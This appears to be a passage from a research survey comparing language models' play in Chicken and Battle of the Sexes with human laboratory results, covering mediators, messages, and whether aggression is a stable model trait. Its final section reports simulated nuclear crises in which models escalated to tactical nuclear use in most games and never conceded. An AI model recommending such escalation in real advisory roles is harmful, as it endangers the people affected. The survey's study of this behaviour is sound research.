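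With other payoffs, a mediator can also raise the players' combined payoff. In a game of Chicken from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the two players' payoffs add up to 12 if both swerve and 9 if only one does. A mediator who has both swerve half the time, and otherwise has only one swerve, gives the pair an average total of 10.5. None of the game's ordinary equilibria reaches that total.

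All of this assumes that the players follow their recommendations. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) relaxes that assumption, because neither people nor AI systems follow every recommendation exactly. The driver with the green light is most at risk if the other disobeys. With Kundu and colleagues' payoffs, going is worthwhile only if the other driver is less than 10% likely to ignore the red light. The driver with the red light should stop unless the other is more than 90% likely to stop on green.

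### What the tested mediator did

The mediator was the most successful of Cobben and colleagues' five interventions. Across all six games, it raised how often play reached the highest combined payoff by 31 percentage points, from a baseline of 62%. Most of that gain probably came from other games, since swerving was already common in Chicken.

Cobben and colleagues describe the mediator as giving private, correlated recommendations based on a known random device. But in their prompts, each side reads that a respected mediator has privately recommended an action that balances its organisation's interests with the stability of the whole system. The prompts don't mention a random device or what the other side has heard.

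The recommended action comes from the same welfare calculation as the promises, so in nearly every Chicken story the mediator tells both sides to swerve and never has them take turns going straight. A self-interested player who knew this would ignore the advice and go straight. The mediator's success shows that models tend to follow advice from a trusted source, but not that they can use a correlated signal.

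Promises and recommendations both aim at mutual swerving in Chicken. A promise to swerve describes what the other side will do, which gives a model a reason to exploit the promise by driving straight, whereas a recommendation describes what the model itself should do.

In Battle of the Sexes, a mediator who recommends the same match to both sides has to favour one of them. The mediator could toss a coin to decide which, but Cobben and colleagues' prompts don't describe any such procedure.

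*CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, has a mediator that acts for the players instead of advising them. Players can hand their decision to the mediator, which plays the same action for everyone who does. In Chicken, it could make both drivers swerve, but it couldn't make one swerve while the other goes straight if both had handed over their decisions.

### Messages in one-shot Battle of the Sexes

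In Buscemi and colleagues' 2025 experiments, messages did not reliably help agents playing Battle of the Sexes agree where to meet. Each agent sent one message, which both could read before choosing. The agents ran on GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick, and neither agent knew whether the other had been told to be cooperative or selfish.

In Vietnamese, the Llama 4 Maverick pair earned at least as much with messages as without them. In English and Arabic, it often did slightly better without messages, especially in one-shot games. The clearest evidence for GPT-4o comes from the ten-round games, where coordination improved considerably without messages but only a little with them. Buscemi and colleagues conclude that communication reduced coordination in this game, although it often improved cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma for Llama 4 Maverick.

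The evidence for harm in one-shot games is weak because the samples are small and the confidence intervals wide. The differences between languages could also be partly chance. A safer conclusion is that one message from each side didn't solve the problem.

In the one-shot games, the messages were long enough to propose an option and give a reason, so length doesn't explain the failure. GPT-4o's messages averaged about 200 to 330 characters, and Llama 4 Maverick's about 310 to 420.

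A more likely explanation is that two messages can recreate the original conflict. If each player proposes its own favourite, they learn only that they disagree. If each then switches to the other's proposal, they still choose different options. This would be the same mistake as in Cobben and colleagues' Chicken stories, where each side responds to the other's stated plan without considering that the other may do the same. Buscemi and colleagues' results don't show how often this happened.

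The players could avoid the problem with a rule for conflicting proposals, such as always following agent 1's. Letting only one player send a message would also work if the other followed it, and economists have tried this with people.

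## How people play, and how models compare

We need to know how people play before we can judge whether a model that swerves in nine games out of ten is timid, or whether one whose copies fail to match in half their games is stubborn. Economists have run both games in laboratories for decades, usually with students and small sums of money. People also often fail to match in Battle of the Sexes. In Chicken, they have swerved less often than most current models do, but the penalty for crashing was far smaller in their games.

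### People in Chicken

Psychologists have studied Chicken since at least 1966, when Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah published *The Game of Chicken*. In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) approximated one-shot play by keeping opponents anonymous and changing them from round to round. Their 192 players, mostly students, chose between actions labelled X and Y. Each player earned 7 points if both swerved and 0 if neither did. If only one swerved, that player earned 3 and the other earned 9. Players were paid a dollar a point for two randomly chosen rounds.

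If the other driver goes straight with probability *q*, the average payoff is 7 − 4*q* for swerving and 9 − 9*q* for going straight. These are equal when *q* is 40%, so players in the mixed equilibrium swerve 60% of the time. The students swerved 59% of the time. Both players swerved in 34% of games, only one swerved in 50%, and they crashed in 16%. The equilibrium rates are 36%, 48% and 16%.

The fit is looser within individual groups of 12 players. Seven of the 16 groups settled near the equilibrium rates. In the other nine, players on one side of the payoff table yielded more often than those on the other, and in three of these the imbalance grew over time. These groups may have been drifting towards a convention about who should yield. Developing one takes feedback from earlier rounds, which a model that answers only once doesn't get.

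These players went straight in about 41% of their choices, so caution doesn't describe them well as a group. Someone avoiding the worst result would always swerve. So would someone who thought the opponent was equally likely to swerve or go straight, because swerving would then have an average payoff of 5, compared with 4.5 for going straight.

Most of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested swerved about 90% of the time, which was also the equilibrium rate for the payoffs in that study. People would swerve as often as the models if they stayed as close to equilibrium on those payoffs as they did on Duffy and Feltovich's, but it is far from clear that they would stay that close.

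### How people respond to the size of the payoffs

At a games festival in Barcelona in 2014, Julia Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues had more than 500 visitors play one-round games against random opponents for lottery tickets. In all 121 games, players earned 10 each if both cooperated and 5 each if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator earned *S*, from 0 to 10 depending on the game, and the defector earned *T*, from 5 to 15. The 20 games with *S* between 6 and 9 and *T* of at least 11 are Chicken, where cooperating means swerving.

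Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues sorted the players into five types by how they played across the whole range. The last column below applies each type's rule to Chicken.

| Type | Share of people | Rule | In Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 20% | Aims for the best possible payoff | Goes straight |
| Pessimist | 21% | Avoids the worst possible payoff | Swerves |
| Envious | 30% | Avoids earning less than the other player | Goes straight |
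| Trustful | 17% | Always cooperates | Swerves |
| Undefined | 12% | No consistent rule | Either |

If the undefined players swerve half the time, these shares imply that people swerve in about 44% of their Chicken choices. This rate is estimated from the rules, not measured, but the same rules imply 47% cooperation over all 121 games, close to the measured 48%.

In the mixed equilibrium, players swerve with probability (*S* − 5)/(*S* + *T* − 15). This probability ranges from 17% to 80% across the 20 games and averages 46%, close to the estimate for people. But the similarity is probably a coincidence, because the types' rules depend only on the order of the payoffs, which is the same in every game of Chicken. The rules therefore predict 44% whether the equilibrium rate is 17% or 80%.

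This makes it hard to guess what people would do with Kundu and colleagues' payoffs. Equilibrium play implies 90% swerving, and the five types imply 44%. The models yield about as often as people would under the first estimate, and twice as often under the second. Duffy and Feltovich's 59% comes from a single set of payoffs, so it doesn't show which estimate is closer. People may also react more strongly to a crash that loses them 10 points than to one that only reduces what they earn, as it did in both of these experiments.

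### Models in the same games

Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, gave the Barcelona games to three small open-weight models, 20 times each. Llama 3.1 8B resembled people most closely over the full range. Its cooperation rates had a correlation of 0.89 with theirs, compared with 0.78 for the equilibrium rates. Qwen2.5 7B followed the equilibrium instead, with a correlation of 0.93.

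These correlations cover all 121 games, most of which aren't Chicken. Cera Palatsi and colleagues give no average for the Chicken games alone, but they describe where each model's behaviour changed. Llama cooperated less when a lone defector could earn more than the 10 points for mutual cooperation, as in every Chicken game. Mistral 7B showed the same change even more sharply, much as the human optimists do. Both models therefore lean towards going straight in Chicken, unlike most of the models in Cobben and colleagues' stories. In Cera Palatsi and colleagues' games, a crash scores only 1 to 4 points less than yielding to an aggressive opponent, so the difference fits the idea that newer models swerve because a crash in the stories would be a disaster. The models' age and size could also explain the difference.

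When Cera Palatsi and colleagues asked Llama for a one-letter answer, its choices looked almost random. They resembled people's choices only after the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning and had Qwen discard answers with faulty logic. The researchers chose the versions of the prompt and the filter that produced the most cooperation in games where cooperating is plainly best. This is a sensible way to remove mistakes, but it makes the comparison with the festival visitors uneven, because their reasoning wasn't filtered.

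The models also received different instructions. Cera Palatsi and colleagues replaced the lottery tickets with 10 euros per point, which the models would never be paid. Models had been trying to beat the other player, so the researchers added that the difference between the two players' scores had no effect on the prize. This addition directly discourages the rule that the envious visitors, the largest group, followed.

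### Advice from a mediator

Duffy and Feltovich's players also played 20 rounds with a computer as mediator. As in Aumann's scheme, the computer made its recommendations privately, and everyone knew the probabilities it used to choose them. Each group played with one of four sets of probabilities.

| The mediator recommends | Both swerved | Exactly one swerved | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% | 50% | 16% |
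| That one player swerve, chosen by a fair coin | 32% | 57% | 11% |
| Mutual swerving in a third of games, one player swerving in the rest | 28% | 58% | 14% |
| A crash in a fifth of games, one player swerving in the rest | 33% | 48% | 19% |
| Mutual swerving in 80% of games, one player swerving in the rest | 36% | 47% | 17% |

The last set of probabilities would have earned players the most, 6.8 points each, if everyone had obeyed, but it hardly changed behaviour. Players told to swerve knew that the other player had probably been told to swerve too, so obeying was worth 6.6 points on average, while going straight was worth 8. They swerved 61% of the time, about as often as with no advice. Under the coin toss, where obeying was the best reply to a partner who obeyed, players told to swerve did so 78% of the time.

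Players told to go straight under the coin toss obeyed only 57% of the time, perhaps because they doubted that the other player would stop. Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, found that such doubts explain much of the disobedience in another version of Chicken. People resisted some of the mediator's recommendations when playing against other people, but followed them when playing against robots that always obeyed.

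In nearly every Chicken story, Cobben and colleagues' mediator told both sides to swerve, and models tended to follow its advice. Duffy and Feltovich's students ignored a similar mediator, but this difference doesn't clearly show that models are more compliant than people. The students knew the probabilities behind the recommendations and could see a chance to exploit an obedient partner, whereas the models knew nothing about what the other side had been told. A fair comparison would give the models the probabilities too.

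### People in Battle of the Sexes

People are also bad at one-shot Battle of the Sexes. *Normative conflict and history dependence*, a study of the repeated game, cites earlier one-shot experiments in which as many as 60% of games ended in a mismatch. If everyone insisted at the same rate, a 60% mismatch rate would mean that people insisted about 72% of the time or, less plausibly, 28%.

A conflict of interest also stops people from using cues that would otherwise work. Vincent Crawford and colleagues reported in 2008 that when the two players' payoffs from a match differed by as little as 2%, people in some simple games matched less often than if they had chosen at random. Claude 4.5 Opus makes a similar mistake. It coordinates almost perfectly on a bare payoff table when the payoffs are equal, but holds out for its preferred outcome when they differ.

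Russell Cooper's group found in 1993 that people coordinated better when told that one player moved first, even though the other player couldn't see that move. GPT-5.6 Luna may use its player number to coordinate in the same way.

Messages help people more reliably than they have helped models. In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1989), people played one-shot games in which they could announce the action they planned to take. Players matched most often when only one of them made an announcement. When both announced at the same time, they matched less often, but still more often than players who couldn't communicate. Three rounds of announcements worked better than one.

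Having a single sender works better because the sender announces their own favourite outcome and the receiver's best reply is to concede. Buscemi and colleagues let both agents send a message, which works less well for people. Their agents also wrote several sentences, while Cooper and colleagues' players could only name an action. We therefore can't tell whether models are worse at using messages or had a harder version of the task.

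People sometimes concede even when a lie would get them their way. *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* (Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of the game in which players earned 1 for matching on their own favourite and either 0.65 or 0.9 for matching on the other player's. Each player knew whether their own value was 0.65 or 0.9, but not the other player's. Before choosing, one or both players could send a message stating their value, truthfully or not.

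In Cabrales and colleagues' experiment, when only one player can send a message, a selfish sender has a reason to claim 0.65 whatever the truth, to make conceding look like a bigger loss. When both can, selfish players could in theory tell the truth in equilibrium. About 80% of messages were truthful overall, and lone senders were mostly honest too. When a lone sender admitted to a value of 0.9, the pair tended to choose the receiver's favourite, so the sender gave up 0.1. Players earned most when only one of them could send a message and least when neither could. So people conceded partly because they were honest about how little they would lose. With Affonso's payoffs and most others used with models, both players know the payoffs, so a model can't show this kind of yielding.

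### GPT-4 with human partners

Of the researchers discussed here, only Akata and colleagues had people play Battle of the Sexes with a language model. They used GPT-4, an older model, in matches of ten rounds, and it did not take turns the way people often do. Against a program that alternated between the two options, GPT-4 chose its preferred option in every round, so the two matched in only half the rounds. It kept doing this when the researchers changed the labels, the currency and the payoffs.

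GPT-4 failed to alternate with the program because it didn't use predictions it could have made. When asked, it correctly predicted the program's next move from the fifth round, or from the third when it was observing a game between two other players. When Akata and colleagues had it make a prediction before each choice, it alternated from the fifth round, and its match rate against the program rose from 50% to 80%.

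Akata and colleagues then recruited 195 people online and paid them a cent per point. Some played with ordinary GPT-4 and others with the version that predicted their move first. People matched more often with the second version and earned about 0.7 points more per round. They were also more likely to believe it was human.

The benefit of predicting the opponent's move first may not carry over to a single round, where there is no pattern to detect. In Hua and colleagues' one-shot games, a guided analysis of the opponent's best replies made no visible difference, which suggests that it doesn't carry over.

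The experiment also doesn't show that people play the game better than GPT-4. Every participant was paired with GPT-4, though some believed they were playing another person, so there were no human pairs for comparison. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) nevertheless lists the experiment as a case of models doing worse than humans. Teo notes that comparing models with humans is often difficult across the broader survey, because many of the human figures come from separate experiments and few of the published differences can be put on a common scale.

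### Why a varied population does better

Even with identical payoffs and instructions, a model playing a copy of itself would not be equivalent to two people playing in a laboratory, because the people would have different habits.

Suppose that half of a large population always insists in Battle of the Sexes and the other half always concedes. If players are paired at random, both insist in a quarter of pairs, both concede in another quarter, and the remaining half match. Nobody has to randomise or reason about the other player. If everyone insists or everyone concedes, no pair matches.

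| Share of people who always insist | Random pairs that match |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 94% | 11% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 59% | 48% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 0% | 0% |

The formula is the same as for two copies that each insist with some probability, so at most half of the pairs in a large mixed population can coordinate. Small groups can do slightly better because nobody plays against themselves. Among 12 people, six who insist and six who yield, 36 of the 66 possible pairs coordinate, or 55%.

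The table shows how a model could predict people well and still coordinate badly. Suppose 59% of people insist, and a model that has learned this must name one action. It always insists, because that is the more common human choice. Pairs of people then coordinate in 48% of their games, while copies of the model playing each other never do.

Private differences between people can lead them to choose differently. In one equilibrium of Cabrales and colleagues' game without messages, players who value the other option at 0.65 insist and those who value it at 0.9 concede. Since 60% of players have the lower value, one player insists and the other concedes in 48% of pairs, and these pairs match. Copies of a model that receive the same payoffs have no such differences to act on.

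In Chicken, a population can earn less when its players behave differently from one another. With Duffy and Feltovich's payoffs, a population in which 60% always swerve and 40% always go straight crashes in 16% of games and averages 5.4 points per player, almost exactly what the students earned. Copies of a model that always swerved would never crash and would earn 7 each when playing one another, but only 3 against an opponent who went straight.

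Two people playing each other are more like two different models (cross-play) than a model and its copy (self-play). In Cobben and colleagues' study, pairs of different models matched in about 53% of Battle of the Sexes stories, better than the 40% in the least successful human experiments. But the stories contain cues that a laboratory payoff table lacks. Without a story, most of the same models matched their own copies in fewer than one in five games.

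## Are aggression and deference stable traits of a model?

Claude 4.5 Opus can seem accommodating and Grok 4.1 Fast aggressive, and Affonso describes models as having "strategic personalities". In people, a personality trait is a tendency that persists across many situations. If aggression were a trait of a language model, a model that goes straight more than others in Chicken should also insist more than others in Battle of the Sexes, and should keep doing so when the wording or the partner changes. Its rank among models should stay similar even if its behavior varies with the payoffs, since even an aggressive player has less reason to push when the penalty for a crash is larger.

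Mostly it doesn't. Models give consistent answers when researchers repeat the same prompt, but their ranking often changes with the game or the wording.

### Across games

The widest comparison comes from Affonso, who collected more than 800,000 decisions from 25 models in 38 games. The games include an ordinary and a high-stakes version of Chicken and two versions of Battle of the Sexes. The models played each game repeatedly, usually for ten rounds, and could see the earlier rounds, so their choices partly reflect how the other player behaved.

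Affonso measures risk-taking as the share of rounds in Chicken in which a model went straight. Twenty of the 25 models scored below 0.09, so they swerved more than nine times in ten. Affonso doesn't report the payoffs for the two versions of Chicken or separate their results, so we can't tell whether a worse crash made the models more careful. Affonso also doesn't give first-round figures for Chicken.

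Affonso suggests that the models swerve because their training penalises extreme outputs. A simpler explanation is that the crash was bad enough to make almost any player swerve. All 20 models swerved even though they came from different developers, so the result is better evidence about the game than about the models.

The two versions of Battle of the Sexes swap which option each player prefers. Comparing a model's choices across the two could show whether it holds out for its preferred option or favours one option regardless of the payoffs, but Affonso reports only a combined coordination rate for all six coordination games, which ranges from 62% to 85%. One of the six is matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching and the other by not matching, so coordinating there isn't a sign of skill.

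Affonso also compared cooperation with bargaining. In the Nash demand game, two players each demand a share of 100 tokens, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 100. This resembles Chicken, since a player gains by being aggressive unless the other player is too. Average demands in the bargaining games ranged from 32% to 51%, regardless of how often a model cooperated in other games. Affonso concludes that cooperation and bargaining are separate dimensions of behaviour.

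If so, we couldn't predict how a model bargains from how it plays the prisoner's dilemma. But the evidence is limited. The demands come from games between 16 mostly cheaper models. The most cooperative of them, Gemini 3 Flash, cooperated 57% of the time, and the Claude models that cooperated about 70% of the time were not included. Affonso also notes that Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41% in the Nash demand game and that OpenAI's newest models demanded more, which suggests some connection between cooperation and bargaining. Most models may also choose something close to an even split because it is the obvious solution, whatever their other tendencies.

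Cobben and colleagues found that models that defect in the prisoner's dilemma have some tendency to go straight in Chicken. Across their 15 models, the share of stories in which both copies cooperate has a correlation of about 0.49 with the share in which both swerve. The correlation falls to 0.08 without Grok 4.1 Fast and the two Qwen models, which score low on both measures. Qwen3 30B also gave many unusable answers, which lower its scores in both games and strengthen the correlation for reasons unrelated to aggression. DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash usually defect in the prisoner's dilemma but nearly always swerve in Chicken.

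The models' behavior differs even more between Chicken and Battle of the Sexes. In the abstract condition, six models (both Claude models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast) reached the highest combined payoff in at least 92% of Chicken games but in at most 16% of Battle of the Sexes games. They almost always yielded in Chicken, and most of them probably insisted in Battle of the Sexes, so neither "aggressive" nor "deferential" describes them. A single rule could still produce both results, such as choosing the option with the higher average payoff against an unpredictable opponent. If these models have a stable trait, it is more likely a rule like this than a preference for yielding or insisting.

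### A possible trait of competitiveness

*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for a trait that extends across games. The study paired ten open-weight models in single-round Chicken and four other games, and ran each pairing 300 times. The other games were Stag Hunt; Colonel Blotto, in which players divide their forces between battlefields; a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms choose how much to produce and higher output lowers the price for both; and a Vickrey auction, in which bids are sealed and the winner pays the second-highest bid.

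Mammadli and colleagues gave each model seven scores for its behaviour and looked for the combination that best separated the models, which they call competitiveness. Models that score high on it tend to go straight in Chicken, produce more than their rival in the duopoly, bid high in the auction and avoid the risky option in Stag Hunt. Competitiveness accounts for 43% of the variation in the seven scores and, based on the weights they report, just over a third of the variation in how often models go straight.

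With only ten models, this is weak support. Even if the seven scores were unrelated, their leading combination would typically explain nearly 40% of the variation by chance. Also, two of the scores come from the duopoly and two from Stag Hunt, and each pair measures closely related behaviour.

The same analysis is evidence against models having a general appetite for risk. Mammadli and colleagues label both going straight in Chicken and choosing the high-reward option in Stag Hunt as risk appetite, but the two have opposite signs in the competitiveness score. The risky action is aggressive in Chicken but cooperative in Stag Hunt. Affonso's index, which counts only Chicken, is therefore a poor guide to how much risk a model will take elsewhere.

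Size and family don't reliably predict how a model behaves in Chicken. IBM's Granite 4.1 model with 8 billion parameters went straight in 96% of games, while the versions with 3 billion and 30 billion never did. Of the ten models tested in Chicken, the two cautious versions earned the most and the 8-billion version earned the least. However, all the games used one platform's default set-up, and the 96% figure might change with a different prompt.

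*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about other games. It tested 41 models in six games and found no uniform bias towards helping others. In a game where a group does only as well as its weakest contributor, 64% of results came close to the best for the group, compared with under 1% in a game about managing a shared resource. This rules out a fixed level of cooperation across games, but some models could still be more cooperative than others in every game.

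### Across wordings

Changing the wording can remove most of the difference between two models. The table shows how often two copies of Claude 4.5 Opus, and two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast, reached the highest combined payoff in Cobben and colleagues' games.

| Game | Opus, story | Grok, story | Opus, abstract | Grok, abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 98% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Chicken | 92% | 54% | 94% | 92% |
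| Battle of the Sexes | 68% | 50% | 11% | 14% |
| Stag Hunt | 70% | 20% | 90% | 37% |

Opus looks far more accommodating than Grok when the games are presented as stories, but the two behave almost identically in every game except Stag Hunt when given only payoff tables. In the table versions, both appear to yield in Chicken and hold out in Battle of the Sexes. The apparent difference in character therefore comes mostly from how the models respond to stories about subjects such as arms races and data breaches. That may still matter in practice, because a deployed agent is more likely to face a described situation than a payoff table.

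When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the share of games with the highest combined payoff fell by 10.6 percentage points on average across the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. The share fell by 15 to 30 points each for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. It hardly changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and it rose for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's sensitivity to wording may be more consistent than its average level of cooperation.

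Seven models appear in both Cobben and colleagues' study and Affonso's, so we can check whether the same models are cooperative in both. Affonso measured cooperation rates across ten repeated games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and presented the games with bare rules and neutral labels.

| Model | Both copies cooperate, prisoner's dilemma stories | Cooperation rate, Affonso's games |
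|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 20% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75% | 69% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 49% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 56% |

The Claude models are near the top of both columns. Among the other five, those that cooperate more in the stories all cooperate less in Affonso's games. Repetition probably explains the Gemini results, since a player can gain by cooperating now if the other player rewards it later. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and never in the last, when cooperation could no longer be rewarded. The two GPT-5 models seem to cooperate only when the game is told as a story. They defected in nearly every round of Affonso's games, and when either played a copy of itself in Cobben and colleagues' abstract prisoner's dilemma, the two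 copies never both cooperated.

Claude 4.5 Opus still cooperated 56% of the time in Affonso's last round. Affonso takes this as a sign that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not have reasoned backwards from the end of the game. The second explanation looks better, because Opus always defects in Cobben and colleagues' one-shot abstract version, where a model that valued cooperation for its own sake should also cooperate. In Affonso's games, Opus usually copied the other player's previous move, and it may simply have done so again in the final round.

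The size of the payoffs and the language of the prompt could also affect how aggressive or deferential a model appears. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) points out that a cooperation rate from a single payoff table may reflect the scale of the numbers rather than a stable property of the model. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change the game in theory, so a consistent player shouldn't react to it. The same check would be easy to run in Chicken, and more informative than changing only the crash payoff, which gives even a consistent player a reason to behave differently.

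*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) compared models' strategies in several languages. The strategy of always defecting was most common in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese. In English and Chinese, models more often kept an action that had worked and changed one that hadn't. The order of the languages was similar for Claude, Llama, Mistral and GPT-4o, and the paper concludes from this that language matters more than the choice of model. But the similar order shows only that language has a consistent effect, not that this effect is larger than the differences between models.

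*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) cites the repeated games of Akata and colleagues as evidence that chat models have stable patterns of behaviour. GPT-4's stubbornness in Battle of the Sexes is only a partial example, because it persisted when surface details such as labels changed, but not when GPT-4 was asked to predict the other player's move before choosing.

### Across versions

How a model plays is a poor guide to how its successor will play. In Affonso's results, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 39% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% for GPT-5 Mini. It rose across Google's Flash models, from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 28% for Gemini 2.5 and 57% for Gemini 3. Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated 69% to 72% of the time, but they span only two closely spaced generations, 4.5 and 4.6.

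The trends are less regular than these figures suggest, and too irregular to predict either company's next model with much confidence. Affonso's 33-fold fall in cooperation at OpenAI compares GPT-4o Mini with the smaller GPT-5 Nano, which cooperated 1.5% of the time. Between the two Mini models, the fall is about eightfold. Cooperation then rose to 23% with GPT-5.3 and 48% with GPT-5.4, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 36% of the time, down from its predecessor's 56%.

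Behavior in Chicken may be more stable across versions, at least among larger models and when yielding is clearly the safe choice. In Cobben and colleagues' Chicken stories, both copies of the model swerved in 91% of games for GPT-4o, 93% for GPT-5.1 and 97% for GPT-5.2. In the prisoner's dilemma stories, cooperation fell from 79% to 44% across the same models, then rose to 59%. But these results cover only one company's models and one set of stories, and the small GPT-5 Nano swerved much less, so it isn't safe to assume that newer models still swerve as reliably.

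### Across partners

In Cobben and colleagues' cross-play, 12 of the 15 models do best when paired with Claude 4.5 Opus, and 14 do worst with Grok 4.1 Fast. Across all six games, pairs with Opus reach the highest combined payoff 67% of the time on average, compared with 39% for pairs with Grok.

Cobben and colleagues reconstructed these pairings from self-play, so the ranking measures how well a model's fixed choices fit with other models' choices, not whether the model changes its behavior with different partners.

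The ranking also depends heavily on the prisoner's dilemma, which makes up nearly a third of the stories. Grok almost never cooperates there, so hardly any pair that includes it can reach the best total. In Chicken, Qwen3 8B is a worse partner than Grok. Its pairs reach the best total less than 60% of the time, compared with 64% for Grok's. The best partner also changes with the game. In Battle of the Sexes, GPT-5.2 reaches the best total with other models 62% of the time, compared with 59% for Opus.

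Affonso's repeated games can test whether a model's behavior depends on its partner, because the models could see what the other player had done. Across the cooperation games, the most cooperative model, Claude Opus 4.6, cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated but less than 5% of the time after its partner had defected. Its overall rate of 72% therefore depends on whom it played. GPT-5 Nano's behavior persisted across partners, since it cooperated only 2% of the time after cooperation and 1% after defection.

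Affonso's overall rates are also harder to compare because the models faced different partners. The nine larger models, including Opus, played only against programs with fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the other player's last move, and played each program once per game. The 16 others also played one another, five times per pairing. In single-round games, Mammadli and colleagues needed about 150 runs of each pairing before their ability to detect differences between models levelled off. Ten-round games yield more data per run, but chance can still strongly affect the result of a single run.

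Evidence is mixed on whether models' caution in Chicken depends on their opponent. Cobben and colleagues' models crashed far more often after reading that the other side had promised to swerve, so their caution depended on what they expected the other side to do. Most of Affonso's models, by contrast, kept swerving across a range of opponents. They may have had a good reason, since going straight in one round can provoke the other player to do the same in the next. Affonso has published the full data, so researchers could check whether the models also swerved in the final round against opponents that had swerved in every earlier round. Swerving then would suggest deference, because a player looking after its own payoff would go straight.

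## From one-shot games to standoffs between agents

Suppose two companies' purchasing agents want the last delivery slot at the same warehouse, and both run on a model that nearly always swerves in one-shot Chicken. One might infer that they won't clash. That inference needs four premises:

- The standoff has the payoffs of Chicken.
- The agent understands its situation as the model in the experiment did.
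- The agent acts as the model advised.
- Earlier encounters and messages make little difference.

Cobben and colleagues acknowledge that their games are symmetric, last one move and have no hidden payoffs, and that the model only gives advice. They argue that a single move is still informative because it isolates the incentives behind a longer interaction. They expect their findings to carry over to asymmetric games and games with more than two players, but make no such claim for repeated games or games with hidden information.

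The expectation about unequal players seems too optimistic for Chicken and Battle of the Sexes, because a difference between the players can determine who yields. Two unequal agents might crash or miscoordinate much less often than two equal ones.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

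Every turn, each leader assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action. The action didn't have to match the signal, and neither leader saw the other's choices before choosing. The 30 possible actions formed a ladder from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. The side on the higher rung gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

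At least one side reached the rung for tactical nuclear strikes in 95% of games and the rung for threatening strategic strikes in 76%. No model chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model took, returning all forces to their starting positions, made up 6.9% of choices.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
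|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The percentages are shares of each model's 14 appearances, with a self-play game counting as two. The wins exclude self-play. The first column probably overstates how often the models fired weapons, because the rungs above a tactical strike include threats. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. It reached that rung twice, both times because of a rule that sometimes moved a nuclear action up the ladder by accident. Gemini chose all-out war once.

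GPT-5.2 changed most between games without a deadline and games with one. It reached tactical nuclear use in only one of six appearances without a deadline, but in all eight with one.

### Whether the crises were games of Chicken

These results look very different from those in Cobben and colleagues' one-shot Chicken stories, where GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always swerved. Both studies used these two models, so model version can't easily explain the gap. It could matter for Claude Sonnet 4, which is older than the Claude models in the Chicken stories.

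The payoffs are a better explanation. In Chicken, yielding is the best reply to an aggressive opponent. In Payne's simulation, a side that yields loses territory, while a side that matches its opponent's aggression loses none, although the fighting wears down both sides' forces. This is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual destruction requires both sides to choose the top rung in the same turn.

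The scenario texts also discourage restraint. One warns that allies will reconsider their commitments if the leader backs down, and another warns that the side that hesitates faces annihilation.

Gemini 3 Flash's behaviour is then less surprising, since its copies seldom cooperated in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma stories. GPT-5.2's copies cooperated more often, and GPT-5.2 was more restrained than Gemini when there was no deadline. Claude fits this pattern less well. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's copies cooperated in most of those stories, but the older Claude Sonnet 4 reached the strategic threat rung more often than either rival.

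*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) removed the crash. Nine models each advised a nuclear-armed state on the last round of a ten-round board game, with the first nine rounds already fixed. According to the prompt, the state's leaders expected to win. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate, and a launch guaranteed victory.

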